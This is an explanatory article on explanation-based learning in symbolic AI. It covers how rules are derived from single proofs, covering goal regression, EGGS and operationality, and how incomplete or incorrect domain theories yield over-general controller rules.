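# Explanation-based learning of controller rules, and what happens when the rules are applied too widely

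## What explanation-based learning is and why a controller might use it

Explanation-based learning (EBL) is a form of machine learning in which a program uses background knowledge to prove why one worked example succeeds, then keeps the general conditions of the proof as a new rule. Researchers in symbolic artificial intelligence developed it in the 1980s, mainly to make problem-solving programs faster. It has also been used to derive rules for machines such as robot arms and simulated aircraft.

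The more familiar way to learn a rule is to collect many examples and look for what they have in common. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) calls this similarity-based generalisation. According to the paper, its basic weakness is that many different rules fit any set of examples, so the program needs a built-in preference for some rules over others (an inductive bias) and cannot justify the rule it learns. EBL uses knowledge instead of many examples. Once a program has proved why a single example works, it can identify the features the proof used and ignore the rest.

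Ellman's (1987) survey *Explanation-Based Learning* illustrates this with hearts, a card game in which players try not to win tricks containing hearts. A student watches a teacher who must follow an eight of hearts and who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts. The teacher plays the seven. The student reasons that it is best to lose this trick, that high cards are a liability later on, and that the seven is the highest heart certain to lose. This reasoning doesn't depend on the score, the number of the trick or the teacher's other suits, so the student drops those details and keeps the general rule of playing the highest legal card that is sure to lose whenever a trick contains hearts. Two tricks later, when spades are led, the same rule gives the eight of spades.

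The student in the example reasoned that shedding a high card is better "all other things being equal", but the finished rule omits that condition. The reasoning was sound for the game the student had in mind. However, a common version of hearts rewards a player for capturing every penalty card, and a player close to doing so would lose the hand by following the rule.

### The basic terms

The standard vocabulary comes from Mitchell and colleagues, whose first example is about stacking objects. The program is given an example of a red box, with volume 1 and density 0.1, standing safely on a blue end table. It already has rules for calculating weight and for treating a stack as safe if the upper object is lighter or the lower one is not fragile. It proves that the box is lighter than the table, then keeps the rule that any object whose volume times density is less than 5 can be stacked on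 any end table. The rule doesn't mention colour because the proof didn't use it.

| Term | Meaning | In the stacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain theory | The facts and rules, usually written by experts, from which the program builds explanations | Weight is volume times density; an end table weighs 5 by default |
| Goal concept | The statement that needs explaining | "It is safe to stack x on y" |
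| Training example | One case in which the goal concept holds | The red box on the blue end table |
| Explanation | A proof tree linking the goal concept to the facts of the example through the domain theory | Safe, because the box is lighter; lighter, because 0.1 is less than 5 |
| Operational condition | A condition the system can check directly, at which an explanation may stop | The box's volume, which its description lists |
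| Precondition | A condition that must hold before the system may apply a learned rule | The lower object is an end table |
| Deductive closure | Everything provable from a given domain theory | It covers this box on an end table, but not on a shelf of unknown weight and strength |
| Over-general rule | A rule whose preconditions admit situations in which its conclusion is false or its action harmful | The rule approves a box of weight 4 on a fragile end table that weighs only 2 |

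The method is needed because a rule's conditions must be operational. Mitchell and colleagues remark that without this requirement there would be nothing to learn, since the definition of the goal concept would already be a correct answer. For example, a system that can only look up volumes and densities cannot use the condition "lighter than the table", even though it is true.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that EBL only draws out what its domain theory implies, which invites the objection that the program learns nothing new. They answer with the example of chess, where the rules determine the best strategy in principle, but a beginner who has just learned them is far from knowing it. The training example can also seem unnecessary, because a program that can explain a solution from its theory could in principle produce one. Ellman replies with the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard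 so that none attacks another. Checking a finished board is easy but finding one is hard, so a solution supplied by a teacher saves a great deal of search. Ellman is more sceptical of the psychological case for EBL. Part of its appeal was that people seem to learn from single cases, but the EBL literature cited no experiment showing that they do.

### From stored robot plans to the two papers of 1986

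The idea is older than its name. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. To fetch a box from the next room, its planning program, STRIPS, might produce a plan with two steps, going through the door and then pushing the box back through it. STRIPS then replaced the particular box, door and rooms with variables and reran its proofs that each step was possible, to find what the variables could stand for. It stored the resulting plan, which could move any object between connected rooms, with the preconditions for the whole sequence. Ellman notes that the general plan allowed the robot to finish in a different room from the one where it started, although in the original plan it returned to the same room. STRIPS could then use all or part of the stored plan as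 a single step in solving a later problem.

Fikes and colleagues separated planning from acting and used a second program, PLANEX, to supervise the robot as it moved, so the robot did not have to rely on the stored proof alone. PLANEX checked whether the steps so far had produced the expected results and which part of the plan the robot could carry out from the current situation. In their hypothetical example, a robot sets out to push a box under a window and finds another box already there. PLANEX would detect that this box serves the purpose and continue with the plan.

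DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, credit the revival of the approach in the early 1980s to independent work by Silver on solving equations, Mitchell on integration and DeJong on understanding stories. DeJong's program read an account of a kidnapping and produced a general outline of kidnapping. It kept the requirement that the victim matter to someone with money and dropped the fact that she wore blue jeans. Ellman describes other work that contributed to the approach, including research on reasoning by analogy and on turning general advice into steps a program can carry out.

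Mitchell and colleagues combined much of this into one general procedure, which takes a goal concept, a training example, a domain theory and a test of what counts as operational. DeJong and Mooney responded in the next issue of the same journal, *Machine Learning*, with objections that were partly technical. They showed, for instance, that the procedure generalised a rule's conditions without adjusting its conclusion to match, so a proof about someone acting on themself could yield a rule about any two people. They also rejected a fixed list of operational conditions, arguing that what a system can check easily depends on the case and changes as the system learns.

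DeJong and Mooney's main complaint was that the procedure generalised too little. The kidnapper in the story telephoned the victim's father, so the learned outline would require a telephone, even though a ransom note would do as well. The stacking rule likewise cannot approve an ashtray for the end table if the ashtray has a default weight of 1 but no recorded density, because the proof happened to obtain weight from volume and density. DeJong and Mooney wanted the program to replace such details with broader knowledge it already had.

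That remedy carries a risk, as one of DeJong and Mooney's own examples shows. Someone shows a robot arm how to assemble a miniature bench by lifting a piece straight up, moving it across, turning it and lowering it so that its pegs enter the holes in a second piece. DeJong and Mooney would have the program replace the first three movements with a single faster command that specifies only the piece's final position and orientation. Because the command doesn't specify the path, it is just as good only if nothing is in the way. If the demonstrator lifted the piece straight up to clear an obstacle, and the domain theory doesn't cover obstacles, the more general rule is worse than one that copies the original movements.

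DeJong and Mooney preferred the name "explanation-based learning" to Mitchell's "explanation-based generalization" partly because an explanation can also help to narrow a rule that is too broad. Their example is a small pail with a suitcase handle. It counts as a cup if a cup is defined as a stable, open vessel that one can lift, but the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. A program could repair the rule only after such a failure, by going back through its proof, finding the step about handles and restricting it. DeJong and Mooney knew of no existing system that did this.

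### Rules for searching and rules for acting

The word "controller" has two meanings in this literature. One is the part of a problem solver that chooses the next step. A search-control rule marks a step as one to try, prefer or reject. Mitchell's program LEX2 learned such rules for integration. It used the solved integral ∫7x² dx to derive that moving a constant outside the integral sign leads to a solution for integrals of the form ∫r₁x^r₂ dx, where r₂ is any power other than −1.

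Ellman distinguishes between when LEX2 could *validly* apply an operation and when it could *usefully* apply it. The program started with conditions for validity and learned narrower conditions for usefulness. A bad rule about usefulness leads the program into a dead end or away from a solution that exists, but it does not produce a wrong integral, because every step is still legal mathematics. Mitchell and colleagues point out that even a correct rule can make the solver slower than before if its conditions take too long to check.

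The other kind of controller acts on a machine. A control law maps the measured state of a physical system to an action on it, for example easing the throttle when an aircraft is flying fast and has little height left to climb. A bad control law can do harm because no separate set of legal moves keeps its actions safe. A search program can return to an earlier line of its working, but an aircraft cannot return to the state it was in before the throttle was eased, and the speed or height it has lost may be what it needed to recover. The knowledge behind the law is also weaker, since the rules of integration are exact and any model of an aircraft leaves something out. The robot of Fikes and colleagues involved both kinds of control. A mistaken step wasted only computing time while STRIPS was planning, but became a physical error once the robot moved.

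In both settings, a single explanation can apply to many states. Dietterich and Flann compare EBL with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour through rewards. When the available actions are fully described, both methods work backwards from the goal, but most reinforcement learning does so one state at a time, while EBL covers whole regions of states at once. EBL therefore needs fewer examples, but an error in one proof can misdirect the controller across an entire region.

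### Why use it on a machine at all

The case for accepting that risk is strongest where the machine keeps changing. Timperley (2015), in *The Integration of Explanation-Based Learning and Fuzzy Control*, starts from modular avionics, aircraft electronics built from exchangeable units that share computing resources. Operators of unmanned aircraft want to swap equipment between missions, and parts wear out or are replaced with newer ones. Control software written for the old parts may then no longer suit the aircraft. The usual answer is to certify each combination of hardware and software in advance, which takes work every time and cannot cover units not yet designed.

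Timperley proposes to write a general strategy into the domain theory and use EBL to turn it into specific fuzzy rules for whichever aircraft is flying. Fuzzy rules are control laws stated in words such as "small" and "large", each covering a graded range of numbers. They run quickly on a small on-board computer, and people can read them. The explanation behind each rule also partly shows an inspector why the rule exists. Timperley uses these explanations as the outline of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ellman had earlier noted a similar advantage of EBL in general, that experts can examine a domain theory before the program has learned anything from it. A readable rule can still be wrong, however, and Timperley found no clear guidelines for certifying aircraft software that adapts.

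Explanation-based learning may also improve a controller's performance, though the evidence for this is thinner. DeJong (1995), in *A Case Study of Explanation-Based Control*, reports that an explanation-based strategy outperformed existing solutions from control theory on one complex system prone to chaotic motion. The strategy used less time and energy and coped better with dynamics missing from the model.

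All of these uses require a learned rule to apply beyond the case it came from. A throttle rule that held for only one flight would be worthless. The preconditions from the proof are the natural way to limit where a rule applies, but they can refer only to what somebody wrote into the domain theory. In *Explanation-Based Learning With Analogy for Impasse Resolution*, Timperley, Mokhtar and colleagues (2016) describe a program that goes beyond the theory when it offers no way to continue an explanation for a new component. The program borrows from a similar component, for instance by treating a fuel cell like a battery. The researchers warn that this can produce over-general rules, and that it may not be clear whether an analogy is useful until the program has made a rule from it.

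## From one worked solution to a general rule

Mitchell and colleagues derive a learned rule's preconditions from its proof in two steps. First, the program uses the domain theory to prove that the training example satisfies the goal concept, extending each branch of the proof until it reaches a condition the program can check directly. Then it works out how much the details of the example could change while every step of the same proof still holds. The stacking problem is small enough to show both steps with all its numbers.

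### Building the proof

In the training example, object 1 is the red box, with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and object 2 is the blue end table beneath it. The definition of the goal concept and the domain theory supply four rules, in which single letters stand for any object or number:

- Safe(x, y) if Lighter(x, y), or if y is not fragile
- Lighter(p, q) if Weight(p, m) and Weight(q, n) and m < n
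- Weight(r, v × d) if Volume(r, v) and Density(r, d)
- Weight(s, 5), as a default, if s is an end table

The program builds the proof by backward chaining. It starts from the statement to be proved, looks for a rule whose conclusion matches it, and then tries to prove the rule's conditions the same way.

The program matches two expressions by unification, which means finding replacements for their variables that make the expressions identical. For example, Weight(object 1, m) unifies with Weight(r, v × d) if r becomes object 1 and m becomes v × d. Weight(s, 5) does not unify with Weight(s, 7), because no replacement turns one number into another. When several sets of replacements work, the program chooses the most general one, which fixes no more than the match requires. In the first example, it leaves v and d open, although setting them to 1 and 0.1 would also make the expressions identical.

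The stacking proof begins with Safe(object 1, object 2). The definition of safety allows two ways to prove this. The first, showing that the table is not fragile, fails immediately because neither the example nor the theory includes any information about the table's fragility. The second is to show that the box is lighter than the table, so the program needs both weights. It multiplies the box's volume by its density and gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The example doesn't include the table's volume or density, so the program uses the default weight of 5. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter and the stack is safe.

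The proof rests on four conditions that the system can check directly: the box's volume, the box's density, the fact that object 2 is an end table, and the comparison of 0.1 with 5. It does not use the fact that object 1 is a box or that it was on object 2. The program therefore does not use the fact that the stack stood as evidence. The theory alone justifies the conclusion, and the example only determines which proof the program builds.

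The choice of example therefore affects the result. DeJong and Mooney imagine someone who knows enough physics to invent the electric lamp by reasoning alone. The hint "try tungsten" would shorten the search but also make it less likely to end in a neon lamp. An expert's demonstration is a fuller hint of the same kind, and a proof built around it reproduces any of the demonstration's inefficient steps.

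### Carrying the goal back through the proof

The finished proof shows that the box's volume matters, but not which other volumes would have been acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues find this out by goal regression. The program takes the goal in its general form, Safe(x, y), and carries it back through the proof one rule at a time, replacing each statement with the conditions under which the rule would establish it:

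1. Safe(x, y) holds if Lighter(x, y).
2. Lighter(x, y) holds if Weight(x, m) and Weight(y, n) and m < n.
3. Weight(x, m) matches the conclusion of the volume rule when m is v × d, so Volume(x, v) and Density(x, d) take its place. Weight(y, n) matches the default rule when n is 5, so "y is an end table" takes its place.
4. No rule has m < n as its conclusion, so the comparison stays, with the replacements from step 3 written in: v × d < 5.

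The resulting rule is that x can safely go on y if x has volume v and density d, v × d is less than 5, and y is an end table. An object with volume 10 and density 0.4 weighs 4, so it can safely go on an end table. With a density of 0.6, it would weigh 6 and the rule would not apply.

A stack may still be safe when the rule doesn't apply to it. The definition of safety also allows any object to go on a table that isn't fragile, but this proof didn't use that alternative. Mitchell and colleagues point out that, for this reason, a learned rule is typically narrower than the goal concept. A second example, in which a heavy crate stands on a bench known to be sturdy, would produce a second rule.

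Full goal regression finds the weakest conditions under which a rule can establish a statement, meaning those that exclude as little as possible. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with Edsger Dijkstra's work on proving programs correct, in which a program's weakest precondition describes every starting state from which the program is certain to finish as required. They use a reduced version of regression that follows only the alternatives and matches in the example's proof. The resulting conditions are as weak as that proof allows, but other proofs may cover further cases.

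Goal regression produces the product of volume and density directly because the proof multiplied the two numbers. Nobody had told the program that this product was worth considering. A program that learned by comparing examples would have to consider a vast number of simpler features before it reached this one, and Mitchell and colleagues add that it might equally well consider whether the two objects' owners were of different sexes.

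The same backward reasoning also applies to sequences of actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe a program by Steven Minton that learned from winning positions in Go-Moku, a game in which a player needs five marks in a row. Starting from the description of a won game, the program worked backward through the moves that had led to it and derived a description of an earlier position from which those moves force a win. That position has three marks in a row, with one empty space at one end and two at the other. In a plan for a machine, the equivalent step turns a description of the desired final state into conditions on the machine's starting state.

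### Which constants become variables

The stacking rule has variables in place of object 1, object 2, the volume of 1 and the density of 0.1, which all came from the example. It keeps the weight of 5 and the category "end table", which came from the domain theory. Both have to stay because the default rule applies only to end tables and always gives them that weight.

Mitchell and colleagues report that several earlier programs, including one of Mitchell's own, took the shortcut of replacing every constant in the proof with a variable. In the stacking problem, this produces a rule that x can safely go on y if x has some volume a and density b, y belongs to some category c, and b is less than some number e. There is always a number larger than b, so the rule would allow a cast-iron stove to be stacked on a wine glass.

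The shortcut also causes a less obvious fault. The box has a volume of 1, so its density and weight are both 0.1, and a program that gives each constant its own variable will treat them as the same quantity. Even with the 5 and the end table restored, the rule would compare the object's density with 5, rather than its weight. It would then approve an object with a volume of 100 and a density of 1, which weighs 100. Goal regression avoids this mistake because it tracks where each number came from rather than matching equal values.

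A rule that keeps every constant is safe but useless, since it only repeats that this box can go on this table. Replacing the objects' names with variables but keeping the numbers helps very little. The rule would still not cover a box of the same material with a volume of 2, even though that box would weigh 0.2, far below the limit.

Mooney and Bennett, in *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*, credit the STRIPS robot planner with the first demonstration that replacing constants with variables is unreliable. In one of its examples, the robot goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and then performs a special push that can only move a box from Room 2 to Room 1. If every constant is replaced with a variable, the plan has the robot go to any room and attempt the push there. Room 2 must stay in the plan because the push requires it.

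The shortcut can also make a rule too narrow, as it does when it forces the robot to return to the room it started from. Mooney and Bennett give another example from circuit design. An engineer builds a circuit for "(a or b) and (c or d)" from three NOR gates, which give the opposite of "or". The proof that the circuit works relies on the last gate receiving the opposites of any two signals. Replacing the letters a to d with variables would keep the two "or"s, which the proof doesn't need. The properly generalised proof also covers a circuit that uses two NAND gates and a NOR gate to combine four signals with "and".

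How far a system generalizes can greatly change the number of rules it learns. Soar, a general problem-solving program that is still in use, learns by condensing its work on a subproblem into a single new rule. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, compares two versions of Soar on written subtraction. Version 9.4 replaced only Soar's internal names for objects with variables and kept all other values. One of its rules covers taking 7 from 0 when the next digit is also 0 and the one after that is 5. Version 9.6 also analyses how the rules used in the solution depended on one another, and its equivalent rule covers any borrowing across a zero. The same subtraction program learned 1,263 rules under version 9.4 and 8 under version 9.6. These counts show how much broader the rules became, but they don't measure how often the rules are right.

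The manual also specifies when a value produced during the work must stay fixed. It stays fixed if the rule that produced it always produces that value, as with the 5 in the stacking proof, or if a later rule accepts only that value, as the special push accepts only Room 2. Otherwise the value becomes a variable, subject to any comparisons the rules made with it.

This analysis works only if the trace contains everything the result depended on. Soar chooses between possible steps using preference rules, and its learning method traditionally left these out, on the assumption that they affected only the speed of the search, not the correctness of the answer. According to Soar's manual, designers sometimes put part of the test for a correct answer into the preferences. A rule learned without them then lacks a condition it needs, so it applies too widely even though each recorded step was sound.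 Soar can now trace back through the preferences that mattered, but the rules it learns this way are more specific.

### Generalising with substitutions: the EGGS method

DeJong and Mooney noticed that goal regression leaves a mismatch between the general conditions and the conclusion. Correcting it requires a second pass through the proof, from the conditions up to the conclusion. They proposed a method that avoids this pass by having the program keep two lists of substitutions as it builds the proof, one for the example and one for the general rule.

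The method depends on what the program is matching at each point. When it matches a rule with a fact or goal from the example, it adds the replacements to the example list only. When it matches the condition of one rule with the conclusion of another, it carries out the unification twice and adds the results to both lists. For the stacking proof, the lists look like this:

| Match | Added to the example list | Added to the general list |
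|---|---|---|
| The goal, Safe(object 1, object 2), with Safe(x, y) | x = object 1, y = object 2 | Nothing |
| Lighter(x, y) with Lighter(p, q) | p = object 1, q = object 2 | p = x, q = y |
| Weight(p, m) with Weight(r, v × d) | r = object 1, m = v × d | r = x, m = v × d |
| Weight(q, n) with Weight(s, 5) | s = object 2, n = 5 | s = y, n = 5 |
| Volume(r, v) and Density(r, d) with the facts about the box | v = 1, d = 0.1 | Nothing |

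Applying the example list to the four rules reproduces the original proof about the box. Applying the general list gives the general proof, whose lowest conditions are the preconditions found by goal regression. The general list includes the 5, which comes from the default rule, but not 1 or 0.1, so those two numbers cannot appear in the general rule. The general list also applies to the conclusion, so if the proof requires two people to be the same person, the conclusion changes along with the conditions.

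Mitchell and colleagues list "0.1 is less than 5" among the facts of the domain theory. If the program matched that fact the way it matches the theory's rules, it would add v × d = 0.1 to the general list, and the rule would cover only objects weighing exactly 0.1. The program must instead calculate the "less than" comparison again for each new object.

Mooney and Bennett named the method EGGS, for Explanation Generalization using Global Substitution. In their version the proof of the example already exists, so the program needs only the general list. It goes through the matches between rules, combines all the replacements into one substitution, and then applies it to the whole proof. They also extended explanations beyond logical proofs to chains of actions in which each action makes a later one possible. They applied EGGS to the stacking problem, robot plans, circuits, integration problems,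 stories and theorems in logic.

Mooney and Bennett (1986) corrected the published procedure in an extended report under the same title. In the conference paper, the program matched each pair of expressions as originally stated, whereas in the report it first applies the replacements gathered so far. If an early match has tied two variables together and a later match ignores the tie, part of the proof can end up referring to a separate person or object, and the resulting rule is too broad.

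Mooney and Bennett also compare how much computation the three methods need. If a proof has *e* matches between rules and *p* expressions in total, the STRIPS method needs *e* unifications and applies substitutions *e* × *p* times. Corrected goal regression needs 2*e* unifications and 2*e* + *p* substitutions, and EGGS needs *e* unifications and 3*e* + *p* substitutions. The stacking proof has 3 matches and 11 expressions, so STRIPS needs 3 unifications and 33 substitutions, goal regression 6 and 17, and EGGS 3 and 20. Mooney and Bennett regard these formulas as rough indications, since some unifications take much more work than others. EGGS can also run while the program is still building the proof, but they say this makes it more elegant, not faster. All three methods arrive at the same general proof, so a correctly derived rule is equally safe whichever method is used.

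### How far down the proof should go

The choice of where the proof stops does affect the rule. Mitchell and colleagues stopped the stacking proof at volume, density and the type of table, because they had declared those conditions operational. The same proof gives different rules if it stops elsewhere:

| Where the proof stops | Preconditions | What the rule covers | What the system must do to check |
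|---|---|---|---|
| At "lighter" | x is lighter than y | Any object on any heavier one | Establish which is lighter, perhaps by repeating the whole proof |
| At the weights | x has weight m, y has weight n, and m < n | Any two objects whose weights the system can obtain, with the first lighter | Weigh both objects or work out their weights |
| At the recorded properties | v × d < 5, and y is an end table | Objects of known volume and density, on end tables only | Look up three facts and multiply two numbers |
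| At the values in the example | Volume 1, density 0.1, and y is an end table | Exact equivalents of the box, on end tables only | Look up three facts |

Segre (1987), in *On the Operationality/Generality Trade-Off in Explanation-Based Learning*, gave the choice its usual name and illustrated both sides of it with the performance of a learning program called ARMS. A rule that stops lower in the proof takes less work to check when it is used, but it covers fewer cases. In the last row of the table, the rule loses nearly all its breadth and saves only a multiplication, so there is almost no reason to stop there.

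The choice affects a machine's speed, but going further down the proof can also make the machine assume something it would otherwise have measured. If the rule stops at the weights, the system has to find out what the table weighs each time, and a robot with scales would detect a light one. If the rule stops at the recorded properties, it includes the default weight of 5, so the robot would never weigh the table.

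DeJong and Mooney objected to a fixed list because it is hard to decide what counts as easy to check. For instance, proving that 2 + 2 = 4 is trivial, but Fermat's last theorem was still unproved when they wrote. Even volume, which is on the list for the stacking problem, is hard to calculate for an irregularly shaped object.

DeJong and Mooney would let the program treat any goal as operational if it already has a general method for achieving it. The program could then remove the lower part of a proof and cancel the replacements that part had added to the general list. For example, if the program can readily recognise a weapon, a rule derived from a case with a gun need only require a weapon. Mooney and Bennett do something similar with a story about insurance fraud, in which a warehouse owner insures the building, burns it down and collects the money. The program needed the fact that the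 property was a warehouse to conclude that it could burn, but the general rule requires only a flammable inanimate object.

Another response is to restrict the rule to cases where its conditions are easy to check. *Reasoning About Operationality for Explanation-Based Learning* describes a program, ROE, that constructs a second proof showing that the new rule's conditions are operational in the training example. ROE generalises this proof too and adds the resulting conditions to the rule. A stacking rule learned this way might apply only to objects with simple shapes, whose volumes are easy to obtain. In *Boundaries of Operationality*, Braverman and Russell (1988) treat the whole problem as finding a boundary across the proof that marks the best level of generalisation, and they regard this as the central task of any EBL system.

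Which level is better depends on what the system is for. In *Varieties of Operationality*, Dietterich and Bennett argue that researchers had used the word "operational" for several different properties. They call a goal *achievable* if the system, when given the goal, takes actions that achieve it within the available time and other resources. They call a condition *testable* if finding out whether it holds is an achievable goal. A testable condition may still be slow to check, or may only approximate the original goal, so they treat efficiency and accuracy separately. For example, a program by Jack Mostow turned the advice "avoid taking points" in hearts into "play low cards in the suit led". A player can follow the new advice at once, but will sometimes take points by doing so.

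Dietterich and Bennett propose comparing such alternatives by assigning a value, or utility, to what the system does. Actions that use fewer resources or come closer to the goal get higher values. If the system will face many problems, the learner should choose the version with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of P(i) × U(i) over all the problems, where P(i) is the probability of meeting problem i and U(i) is the utility of what the system does about it. The effort of checking a rule counts even when the rule turns out not to apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, make the same point about rules that guide a search, whose total benefit has to outweigh the total effort of testing them.

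Under this measure, the best version may fail completely on some problems. Dietterich and Bennett cite MetaLEX, Richard Keller's program for improving an integration solver, which made the solver very efficient on most problems but unable to solve others it could solve before. That may be acceptable for integrals. In an aircraft, the rare cases include engine failures and stalls, and a controller tuned to routine flight could score well on average while handling them badly. The measure prevents this only if the designer gives failure in such a case a negative utility large enough to outweigh its low probability.

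## What the domain theory guarantees and how the guarantee fails

A rule learned by EBL comes with a conditional guarantee. If every statement used in the proof is true, and every step of the proof is valid, then every case that meets the rule's preconditions satisfies the goal concept. With T for the domain theory, P for the preconditions and G for the goal concept, the generalised proof establishes:

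T implies that, for every x, if P(x) then G(x).

The program stores only "if P(x) then G(x)" and from then on applies this rule without going back to T, although the rule is no more certain than T. Ellman calls this kind of learning "justified generalisation", meaning that the result must follow logically from the background knowledge and the training examples.

The guarantee also helps with finding faults. If an object meets the preconditions and the stack collapses, either the proof contains an invalid step or one of the statements it used is false. For the stacking rule, the false statement could be the formula for weight, the default weight of an end table, or the definition of "lighter" or "safe". The definition of "safe" is the easiest to overlook because the program treats it as the meaning of a word rather than a claim about the world. A ball that weighs 3 on a table that weighs 5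 meets the definition, but will roll off if the tabletop slopes.

### What the example leaves untested

The rule follows from the theory, so the training example cannot make it more credible. Often, a successful example is not even a small test of the theory itself.

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether end tables weigh 5 or 2. They watch the red box, which weighs 0.1, stand safely on a table. Both expected this equally, so neither has a reason to change their mind. A hundred more boxes lighter than 2 would not settle the matter. Only an object weighing between 2 and 5 could, and only on a fragile table, because the definition allows anything to go on a sturdy one. EBL does not look for such a case. It needs only one success, and a person giving a demonstration will usually pick an easy one.

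DeJong (2009) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Cognitive Science, and Explanation-Based Learning* that confidence in conventional machine learning grows with the number of examples. In standard EBL, however, a second example with the same proof produces the same rule and adds no support for it.

### Incomplete, intractable, inconsistent and incorrect theories

Mitchell and colleagues concede that for most real tasks it is unrealistic to assume a domain theory strong enough to prove what the program needs. They classify inadequate theories as incomplete, intractable or inconsistent. Their list omits the simplest case, a theory that is consistent and easy to use but false.

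| Fault | Example | What the program can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Economics cannot prove why a particular share doubled in price within a year | It cannot finish the proof |
| Intractable | The rules of chess determine whether a given opening move leads to at least a draw, but the proof is far too long to construct | It runs out of time |
| Inconsistent | An end table weighs 5 by default, but 2 according to its volume and density | It obtains two different weights, if it happens to work out both |
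| Incorrect | An end table weighs 5 by default, but this one really weighs 2 and nobody has recorded its volume or density | Nothing |

A program that cannot finish a proof learns nothing, which is a loss but does no harm. When the theory is incomplete, designers can instead let the program accept a plausible explanation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that even a weak theory of economics would mark a company's cash reserves as relevant to its share price and its president's middle initial as irrelevant. That guidance is useful, but a rule built on it has not been proved and could be wrong.

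People deal with intractable theories by using simpler approximations. In chess, for example, they may assume that the king is under no threat if many friendly pieces surround it. This is quick to check and usually right, but it is false in a smothered mate, where a knight gives check and the king's own pieces block every escape. The approximation makes the theory tractable but incorrect. Mitchell and colleagues left for later research the question of how a program could judge when an approximation is safe to use. The same problem arises for every controller of a physical system, because every model of such a system is approximate.

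### A stack that the rule wrongly approves

The default weight shows how an incorrect theory produces an over-general rule. Suppose a fragile glass end table has a volume of 4 and a density of 0.5, so it weighs 2, and a crate has a volume of 8 and the same density. A program using the learned rule calculates the crate's weight as 8 × 0.5 = 4 and approves the stack, because 4 is less than 5 and the lower object is an end table. But the crate weighs twice as much as the table, and the table is fragile, so the stack satisfies neither of the alternative conditions for safety. The program will make the same mistake on this table with any object that weighs at least 2 and less than 5, which at a density of 0.5 means any volume from 4 up to, but not including, 10.

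For a table that weighs 9, the default of 5 is too low. The program would not apply the rule to objects weighing between 5 and 9, even though all of them would be safe, but this error would do no damage. A default of 5 could therefore be an accurate average for end tables and still be dangerous for every fragile table that weighs less than 5.

If someone has recorded the glass table's volume and density, the theory contains the information needed to avoid the error. Mitchell and colleagues use this case as their example of inconsistency, because the theory then gives the same table two weights. However, a program that tries the default first need not calculate the second weight, and once it has stored the rule, it doesn't look up the table's volume at all. Mitchell and colleagues add that inconsistency also makes it difficult to combine what a program learns from several examples, since the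 explanations may rest on conflicting assumptions.

### Why better rules do not remove the problem

An expert could replace the default weight with something more careful, but this only helps up to a point. Oblinger and DeJong illustrate this with the rule that birds fly. To make it true, one would have to add that the bird is alive, is not a penguin, is sane, and so on without end. In a 2009 talk, DeJong calls this by its standard name, the qualification problem, and says it affects most general statements about the real world. The stacking rule would need to mention sloping tables, round objects, wet surfaces and people leaning on the furniture.

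The usual solution, according to Oblinger and DeJong, is to replace the real domain with a micro-world that matches it down to a fixed level of detail. A finite set of rules can be exactly true of the micro-world, and proofs about it are reliable. DeJong objects that the connection between the micro-world and the real one lies outside the formal theory. Even after a program checks that its rule follows from the theory, it cannot determine by logic alone whether the theory fits the real domain.

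Exceptions also accumulate along a proof. Suppose each rule in a theory holds in 98% of cases and the exceptions are independent. Then all the rules in a four-rule proof hold in about 92% of cases (0.98⁴), and all the rules in a twenty-rule proof hold in about 67%. The conclusion may still be true in some of the remaining cases, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. This is a problem for EBL, which saves the most work when the proof is long.

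### Treating a missing proof as a disproof

Some over-general rules come from the way a program reasons, even when an expert would accept every rule in its theory. One source is the way the program handles "not". In the stacking example, the program could not show that the table was not fragile, so it compared the weights instead.

Many programs would instead have used negation as failure, a convention in the programming language Prolog that treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. Such a program would look for a proof that the table is fragile, find none, and conclude that the table is not fragile. It would then declare the stack safe without calculating any weights, and learn a rule that anything can go on top of any object it cannot prove is fragile. With less information about an object, the program would be more likely to allow things on top of it.

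The convention works well when the records are complete. If an airline's timetable lists no flight on Sunday, it is reasonable to conclude that there isn't one. The convention fails when a fact is missing because nobody has checked. Unlike an ordinary proof, which stays valid when facts are added, a proof that relies on the convention becomes invalid once someone records that the table is fragile. A rule based on such a proof is sound only if the program repeats the unsuccessful search each time it uses the rule and the records would have contained the fact if it were true.

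Soar's documentation explains the fault in detail. *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* (Rosenbloom and Laird, 1986) describes chunking, Soar's learning method, as similar but not identical to explanation-based generalisation. Soar works on a subproblem in a temporary workspace, but the rule it learns refers only to the original problem. According to Soar's manual, the work may include a test that some item is absent. If the item is absent from the original problem, the learned rule can include that test. If it is absent only from the temporary workspace, Soar has no clear way to express what kept it from appearing there, so it leaves the test out.

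A robot might use its workspace to list the obstacles on a path and move forward if the list is empty. The rule learned from this could move the robot along similar paths without checking for obstacles. Soar has a filter that rejects such rules, but it is off by default because many tests for absence are harmless, and in some programs they are so common that the filter would prevent all learning. A programmer can leave the filter off and copy the list into the original problem, where Soar can include its emptiness as a condition of the rule.

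A similar fault arises when a program recognises that it has finished because nothing is left to try. No particular fact about the original problem led to that result, so the rule Soar builds from it has no conditions. Soar rejects this rule but keeps the result, and any later rule that relies on the result will be over-general. The programmer can prevent this by adding a special marker that stops Soar from learning in these cases, a fix the manual calls "a bit of a hack".

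### Knowledge that guided the reasoning but is missing from the proof

A proof can also leave out knowledge that the program needed to get the right answer, as when Soar's learning ignores its preference rules. For example, a route planner might have a rule that a vehicle can cross a river by driving over a bridge, and a preference rule that makes it choose bridges strong enough for the vehicle. Its plans are all safe. But if it uses only the first rule to prove why a plan succeeded, it will learn that any vehicle can use any bridge.

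The learned rule is true only in situations where the hidden preference would have led to the same choice. One remedy is to identify those situations by explaining the choice as well as the plan, and add them to the rule's preconditions. Another is to rewrite the domain theory so that the crossing rule mentions the weight limit. Ordinary EBL will then find the limit. The same reasoning applies to hidden assumptions about which conditions are easy to check, so the program ROE constructs a second proof about them.

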